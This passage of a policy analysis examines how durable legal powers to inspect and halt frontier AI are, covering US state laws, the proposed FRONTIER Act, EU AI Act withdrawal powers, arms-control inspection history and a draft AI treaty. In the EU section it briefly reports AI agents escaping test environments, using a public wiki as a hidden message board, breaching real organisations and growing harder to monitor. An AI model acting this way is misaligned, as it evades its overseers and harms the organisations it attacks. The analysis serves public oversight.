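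The Illinois audit is even better protected, because the company has to hire an auditor every year whether or not any official is paying attention. Journalists and rival companies could notice if the results did not appear. But an attorney general could still decline to penalise the company.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. SB 53 will remain law, but the shutdown power that his expert panel proposed in November is still only advice. His successor could drop it, or veto a bill that enacts it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom went from rejecting a shutdown requirement to promoting a stronger one in about two years, so a governor's position can also change without an election.

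Party affiliation is a poor guide to what new officials will do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a majority of governorships in November and took over attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. But Newsom is a Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier AI bill, is a Republican.

### Pressure without a federal law

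Congress can preempt state law but has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

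Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. He is probably right that preemption requires a statute and can't be done by executive order, but states have retreated without losing in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending, although its governor had doubted the original law from the start.

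In February 2026 the White House sent a letter to the majority leader of Utah's state senate calling Fiefia's bill, which required safety plans and incident reports, "unfixable". The bill had the unanimous support of a House committee but died in the Senate after the letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator in a primary with almost 70% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

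### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed preemption by statute. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The freeze and the draft's federal audit rules would have expired together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance.

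In July they introduced the safety provisions separately as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its preemption clause has no expiry date and would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state might argue that "new" exempts duties already in force, but that reading would contradict the sponsor's stated purpose.

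In return, the bill would create stronger rights than any of the three states has. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company had followed its own framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first.

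Under the bill, an inspection could also lead to a halt. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then issue a 90-day order, renewable on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let officials act before an incident and would cover unreleased models.

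But both the verifier's licence and the shutdown order would come from officials who answer to the president. The bill would end state enforcement immediately, but the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the department licensed one with the capacity to take on work. Because the bill sets no deadline for that first licence, an administration that disliked audits could sign the bill, license nobody and leave only the weaker compliance audit, for which developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor.

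State attorneys general would keep a secondary role. They could ask to receive reports and could sue developers for penalties or an injunction, but no state official could issue the emergency order. A federal suit over the same violations would also pause the state's suit, so a US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could sue it and then settle on easy terms.

The preemption clause does not mention emergency shutdowns, so California could argue that the bill left it free to adopt its panel's proposal. Companies would probably answer that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme. If California won, it would have a right to halt but no power to require the audits and incident reports it would need to decide when to use it. It could still sue under general laws, as Bonta did over the Hugging Face breach.

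Another clause would make the bill's procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to the June export controls, but Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could try to avoid the new procedure by giving a similar reason.

The bill also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the more serious gap is that an employee who made such a report could lose their job. Auditors often need staff to tell them where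 to look, so dropping the protections would weaken inspection too.

### A federal floor

On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary under which federal rules would set a minimum, overriding only state laws that protected people less. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Courts or officials would have to decide which laws were more protective, which isn't always obvious. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would presumably give way to the bill's 72-hour deadline. Illinois's audit is harder to classify because the federal audits would be at least as demanding on paper, but an Illinois audit might protect people more if the federal government had stopped enforcing its own. To keep the state right as a backup, the bill's final text would need to preserve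 it even where the federal duty was identical.

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and perhaps a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill was still being rewritten at the end of November. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse on January 3 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump's administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so either side could block the other's version.

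At a December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If they are right, the state laws will survive mainly because Congress can't agree on what should replace them.

### Three states, one audit

Similar laws in several states are harder to neutralise through elections than one state's law, because a California governor who ignores reports has no authority in New York or Illinois. For now, this protects incident reporting much more than inspection, because neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Officials in other states can read what Illinois developers publish, but if Illinois repealed its audit requirement, California and New York would have nothing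 to replace it.

Even three identical audit laws would share a weakness. If, as in the earlier illustration, each faces a 15% yearly risk of lapsing, most of it from a shared 10% risk (here, preemption), a third law raises the chance that at least one survives ten years only from 28% to about 32%. Adding more states could never raise it above the chance that Congress leaves them alone:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.349.

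The number of states with audit laws would also affect what Congress does. More laws give companies more reason to lobby for preemption, but they also create more opponents of it. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

The industry's main objection is that following many rulebooks will cost companies a lot. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general (CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone), so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of three similar laws for a handful of very large developers.

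Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, makes a better case by pointing to rules that conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. The frontier laws have no such obvious conflict. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's normal 15-day deadline. His worry about small businesses doesn't fit the frontier laws either, because they reserve their heaviest duties for large developers.

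His argument about audits is stronger. He wants lawmakers to define what an audit measures, and against which standards, before they require one. If ten states each demanded a separate audit of the same framework, the later ones would probably add more paperwork than safety. States could avoid most of that paperwork by accepting one another's audits, but then one lenient auditor could mislead all of them.

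## The European Commission's power to inspect and withdraw AI models

The European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, can order a frontier developer to stop supplying a model in Europe. No American state has a comparable power. The Commission has had this power, and the right to inspect the model first, under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office handles the cases. By early December the office had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, but the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of any model or an order to withdraw one.

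### Which models the Act covers

The powers apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks they must address include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

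Models on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The duties already apply to any frontier model released there in 2026. Separate rules start on December 2, 2027 for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

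### From a warning to a withdrawal

Suppose an American company releases a model in Europe, and a month later security researchers show that it can break into the control systems of water companies with little human help.

The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is a low standard, but under Article 18 of the panel's rules, a majority of all its members must vote for the alert. The Commission can then use its powers but does not have to. Under Recital 163, an explanatory passage that does not bind the Commission, alerts should lead to follow-ups such as investigations. The Act sets no deadline for the panel to vote or for the Commission to respond. The Commission can also act without an alert.

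The Commission would probably begin by asking the company for information. Article 91 lets it demand whatever it needs to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, such as the results of the company's own hacking tests. The company has to answer by a deadline the Commission sets, and the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading reply.

The AI Office could then test the model itself. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The water companies' case would meet the second condition, so the Office could skip the written questions. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents national governments, but it does not need the Board's consent.

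*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's procedural rules of July, sets out what testers can demand. They can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's employees have, which is broader than METR's access at Anthropic. The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of what the testers do, which should make it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

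The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it counts against METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience. The Commission sets a deadline for the company to provide access, but neither the Act nor the procedural rules limit how long the tests can take.

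If the tests confirmed the danger, the Commission could use Article 93, which lets it require new safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model.

Article 93 is oddly worded in two ways. Read literally, it requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a new safeguard but not before it orders a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The article also lets the Commission enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the special duties for models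 with systemic risk. The Commission would therefore have to order safeguards, or threaten a withdrawal or a fine, to make the company improve its security.

Before ordering anything, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offered, for example, to block requests about industrial control systems, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter. The Act sets no time limit on the dialogue, no deadline for obeying an order, and no date on which an order expires.

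All this could take months, but the July rules contain a faster route. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The company in the example might have broken it by failing to test for the ability that the researchers found. But the company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators never granted, because the articles behind the July rules cover evaluations and fines. Article 101 also doesn't include defying an interim measure in its list of offences that the Commission can fine.

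The Commission can fine a company for defying an ordinary Article 93 order or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

Because the limit depends on last year's revenue, it falls behind when a company grows quickly. Suppose the company earned $20 billion last year and will earn $60 billion this year, a fifth of it in Europe. The largest possible fine is

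0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

while its European sales are worth $12 billion. If the model accounts for much of those sales, paying the fine is far cheaper than withdrawing it. Patell and Guest's power shift problem therefore arises here too. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which would mount up over time, but it sets no rate for them.

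The company could challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Recital 169. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The EU treaties give a company two months to sue, and suing does not suspend a decision unless a judge orders it. This rule favours the Commission, since a final judgment can take years and the model may be obsolete by then.

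### Models that never reach European customers

The Commission's powers are much less certain over a model that its developer has not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The developer also has nothing to withdraw if it has never supplied the model to anyone.

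Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, takes a broader view. On December 1 she said developers may not continue to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Her position is strongest for a model its developer intends to release in Europe. The European Commission points out that developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before release.

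A company that never planned to release its model would have a better argument that the Act did not apply. But Recital 97 of the Act exempts internal use only if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A model that wrote most of the code for a developer's commercial products might count as essential to them, and one that broke into a European company's network would probably affect people's rights.

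The attacks of 2026 have raised this question in practice. The Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic by October, when *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. OpenAI had already filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The filing suggests that OpenAI did not want to dispute the Act's reach, but it doesn't mean the company accepts that the Commission could have stopped its training run.

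The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", which is vaguer than New York's 72-hour deadline. Cornelißen relays a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Commission would not disclose when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement.

The Commission can do even less about a model that is available only outside the EU. Article 93 concerns supply on the EU market, so a company could obey a withdrawal order and still serve customers elsewhere. In the example, a criminal with an American account could still use the model against European water companies. A recall would also have little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

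### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

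The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, as Mondaq explains. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so the companies would have been unwise to ignore the requests.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By late November it had asked both companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

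So far the Commission has mostly used the mildest of its powers, as it said it would. It calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Dialogue may well get answers faster than a legal dispute. But three breaches of real organisations by Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face were serious enough that one might have expected a formal evaluation by December, if only to show that the Commission can carry one out.

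The Commission may not yet have enough staff to use these powers. The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to cover dozens of companies, and experts who can test a frontier model can usually earn more working for its developer. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help a small staff decide what to investigate.

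The Commission is also getting outside help. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apparently by agreement with the companies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that in November the Office chose a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop and run tests of hacking ability. The group includes France's national testing laboratory. Capgemini helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers, as Faculty's parent company does.

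More testers would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants a public list of these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them and the EU AI Office could compare them. The Illinois audits have a similar weakness, but the Commission is better placed than an Illinois auditor because it can run its own tests and reach its own view of the risk.

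### How hard the power is to repeal

Repealing the AI Act takes the same procedure as adopting it, so the Act is not formally entrenched, but the procedure is demanding. Only the Commission can propose a change. A majority in the European Parliament must then agree, along with at least 15 of the 27 national governments in the Council, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments with more than 35% of the population between them can block it.

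No single government can undo the Act, though, because EU law overrides national law. If a party hostile to AI regulation won power in France or Germany, it could not repeal the Act or block an order against a model. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models itself, so that supervision does not depend on national authorities, which have been slow to prepare for their share of the work. In November the Commission was still pressing Estonia to set up its supervision of other AI systems, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

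The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, shows that the EU can change the Act quickly when its institutions agree. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, less than two years after the Act did. It delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year, officially because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

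But the Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers to evaluate and withdraw models. It also made parts of the Act stricter, including a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on December 2, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators could easily have weakened the powers over frontier models but did not. This is better evidence of support for those powers than the formal difficulty of repealing them, though they had not yet taken effect or caused any company a loss.

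More changes may be coming. In late November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, gave Commission president Ursula von der Leyen a plan that listed simpler rules among the ways to speed up progress. The Commission will review progress in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*. The plan covers industry broadly, from hospitals to farms, and simpler rules for those users need not affect the power to withdraw a frontier model. But it shows that pressure to loosen the Act comes from inside the Commission as well as from Washington.

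### American pressure and the next Commission

The United States can retaliate against enforcement in several ways. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country. The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so it could be tempted to treat a developer leniently in return for lower tariffs on cars. An independent regulator would find it harder to make that bargain.

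American officials could also interfere with inspection directly. During the June export controls, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to show European testers either of the affected models. If US and EU demands conflicted, an American company would probably obey its own government and hope that the Commission accepted this as an excuse.

Still, the pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital competition, according to etailment, though a fine is a smaller provocation than withdrawing an American company's main product. The pressure may ease. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that EU leaders hope Trump's losses in the November midterms will make a global agreement on AI easier.

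The next planned change of leadership comes in 2029, when Europeans elect a new Parliament in June and a new Commission should take office late in the year. National leaders nominate the Commission's president, and Parliament votes on the choice. A single shift in public opinion could therefore change the Commission, Parliament and the Council, which would all have to agree to a repeal, although the Council changes more gradually because national elections fall in different years. Commissioners are well protected between elections, because no national leader can dismiss them and Parliament can only force out the whole Commission, with a two-thirds vote.

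A new Commission could also pursue offences that its predecessor ignored. The July rules give it five years to impose a fine, so an offence from December 2026 would remain punishable until December 2031. A request for information or for access to a model restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The new Commission could reopen a case that the old one had closed if the company had broken its commitments or the model's risks had changed significantly. A Commission that favoured a developer would therefore give it less lasting protection than Pam Bondi tried to give the companies that kept TikTok running.

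A new Commission that disliked the Act could limit itself to informal requests for five years without breaking the law, because Articles 90 to 101 say only that it "may" use its powers. The EU treaties let national governments and the Parliament sue the Commission for failing to act, and unlike American plaintiffs, they need not show that they suffered an injury. But they would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, which is hard when the law gives it a choice. Inaction would remain legal even after a public alert from the scientific panel, though the alert would make it more embarrassing.

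### Durable, but unused

The Commission's power is arguably the most durable right to halt frontier AI now in force. It is held by a public body outside the company, under a statute written for AI. The Commission can also inspect models, so it doesn't have to rely on what developers choose to disclose. Ending the power would take a proposal from the Commission itself and the agreement of two other institutions. By contrast, OpenAI's Foundation could give up its control of the company with one board decision, and a new US commerce secretary could abandon the threat of further export controls without telling anyone.

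However, the power has existed for only four months, under the same Commission that proposed the Omnibus. Nobody has yet lost money because of it, so few people have a strong reason to fight it. The voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain may have lasted partly for the same reason. Nobody will know whether the Commission would hold firm until it first orders the withdrawal of a popular model, which would anger the model's users, its developer and probably the US government at once. The Commission might hesitate, as the Swiss regulator did with Credit Suisse.

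An unused power can still influence behaviour, since a developer might fix a model during a dialogue with the Commission for fear of a recall. Most evidence of this would be in private correspondence. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. One evaluation that a developer had resisted would be better evidence of the Commission's resolve than another round of questions.

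## International inspectors: the arms-control record and a draft treaty on AI

The European Commission has yet to announce a formal inspection of any AI model, but international arms inspectors have decades of experience with governments that want them to leave. In Iran, and under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspectors kept their access through most changes of leadership and lost it mainly because of wars, disputes and expiring agreements. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have modelled a draft AI treaty on such agreements. It would put American and Chinese inspectors in data centres in each other's countries.

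### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

Iran's basic inspection agreement dates from 1974, under the Shah. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that Iran does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The 1979 revolution replaced the whole government, but the new rulers kept the agreement. However, the agency later found that they had concealed nuclear work for years.

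Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, five other powers and the EU gave inspectors much more access. In return for sanctions relief, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and let inspectors visit its enrichment plants every day. Inspectors used cameras and electronic seals to monitor the plants between visits. The agency could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If inspectors asked to see a site that Iran had not declared, Iran could delay access for at most 24 days.

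Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, as he had promised in his campaign, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump did not need anyone's consent to leave. He clearly broke his predecessor's commitment to lift sanctions. But inspection was one of Iran's commitments, and the inspectors kept their full access for almost three more years.

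Iran cut that access in February 2021. Its president was still Hassan Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the deal, but hardliners had won the 2020 parliamentary elections. After assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist that November, parliament passed a law, over the government's objections, to end the extra inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. The agency could still visit declared enrichment plants under the 1974 agreement, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Under Rouhani's successor, Ebrahim Raisi, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022 and barred several of its most experienced inspectors in 2023.

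War did more damage to inspections than any election. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, but the attack prevented inspectors from visiting it the next day as planned. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war, which began on February 28, 2026, also hit nuclear facilities. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

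In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched almost to weapons grade.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports the reply of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Both sides are partly right. The 1974 agreement is still in force and Iran is obstructing it, but Iran admitted inspectors to its enrichment plants until the bombing began. Any Iranian government that expected more air strikes would have a reason to hide its uranium.

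### Two missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left the gates. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but Russia and other successor states took on its obligations, and the inspections continued until 2001, when the 13-year period set by the treaty ended.

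The ban itself had no expiry date. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the United States left the treaty that August. A new president made the decision, but he inherited the dispute, and America's NATO allies agreed that Russia had broken the treaty. The right to inspect had ended 18 years earlier, so neither side could use it to settle the dispute.

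New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. Inspections continued after Vladimir Putin returned to the Russian presidency in 2012 and through most of Trump's first term, until both countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. A change of leadership then saved the treaty, which had 16 days left when Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Trump had held out for different terms, but Biden and Putin quickly extended it by five years, the most it allowed.

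The inspectors never went back, though. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit the Americans, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Putin, who had agreed to the extension two years earlier, suspended the treaty in February 2023 and blamed Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, and its terms did not permit a second extension. Putin had offered to respect its limits on weapons for another year, but without inspections.

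The fixed terms therefore ended one set of inspections and prevented the other from resuming without a new agreement. An AI treaty with a fixed term would carry the same risk, because its inspection rights would expire unless two governments were willing to renew them at the same time.

### Do new leaders break their predecessors' promises?

Three agreements are too few to show how often a new leader breaks an international commitment. The political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied this question using military alliances in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009).

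They recorded whether each new leader relied on different groups in society from the last one, as when a left-wing party replaces a conservative one. They compared how likely states were to violate their alliances with and without such a change. A leader with different supporters made a violation more likely in non-democracies but made little difference in democracies. Their explanation is that a democratic leader has to satisfy a broader range of people, many of whom also supported the old policy, and faces more institutions that can obstruct a reversal.

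*Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), by Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll, found a similar pattern in votes at the UN General Assembly. Countries shifted their votes when a leader with different supporters took over, but not simply because the leader was new. The shift was larger in non-democracies.

If these results carry over to AI, an American election may threaten a treaty less than one might expect, and a political upheaval in China could threaten it more. An orderly handover within the Communist Party might not change the leader's supporters much. But alliances are an imperfect guide to inspections, because an ally may go decades without having to act, while a government that admits inspectors has to put up with them every week. The Iran deal fits the theory better than it first appears, because it bypassed the Senate, one of the institutions supposed to make a democracy's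 promises reliable.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international halt that could last decades. They want to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. Their draft treaty is an illustration, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

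An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would monitor compliance, and either council member could veto its decisions. The director-general could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both members approved it.

A new government therefore could not loosen the treaty's rules alone, but it could easily paralyse the organisation set up under it. A US president who opposed the treaty would need China's consent to raise the limit on training. But the draft's voting rules would allow the president to veto the technical body's decisions and refuse to approve its budget from the first day, and to block a successor once the director-general's four-year term ended.

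If new leaders in both countries disliked the treaty, they could rewrite it together. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees. The other member countries have no vote and can only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

An earlier version gave the two powers less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, provides for a council of 15 countries that usually decides by majority, so a hostile American president would have only one vote in 15. This would make the treaty much harder to paralyse, but it would also be much harder to persuade Washington or Beijing to sign it.

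### Limits on training and a count of the chips

The draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model has systemic risk. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its training code and data for review. It also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

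This is a right to halt as well as inspect, and refusing to take part would not allow a developer to start its run. If a new president withdrew the American inspectors, nobody could lawfully begin a run of this size anywhere. The earlier version treats 30 days without a response as approval unless the inspectors ask for more time, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's blueprint for federal testing, under which the model can go ahead if a deadline is missed.

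The power to stop a run already under way is weaker. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the general veto appears to cover that order too. If so, a new American government could veto a pause on an American company's run, though China would see it do so.

The draft treaty uses chip tracking to check that nobody is training AI in secret. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost a total of about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The owners could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and use cameras, power readings and visits to monitor how the facilities used them. If the technical body could not verify what a facility was doing, the operator would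 have to switch off its chips.

A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24, according to Scher and colleagues. That is why they tolerate clusters of this size outside the system. But a new government would control far larger declared facilities. At a realistic speed of about 10^15 calculations per second for each chip, 10,000 H100s would reach the forbidden level in

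10^24 / (10,000 × 10^15) = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, would take less than 12 days. These figures assume that the code is ready and the chips are wired together for training. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips, so the government might first have to rewire the building. Even so, it could probably finish a large run before other countries had agreed on sanctions.

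Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that letting chips exist leaves too little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They would still allow chips because people benefit from existing AI, and because they think strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries would keep what they had already learned about its chips. That knowledge would go out of date as the chips were moved, much as the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium. Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because large data centres use so much electricity that intelligence agencies can probably find any with more than about 10,000 H100s.

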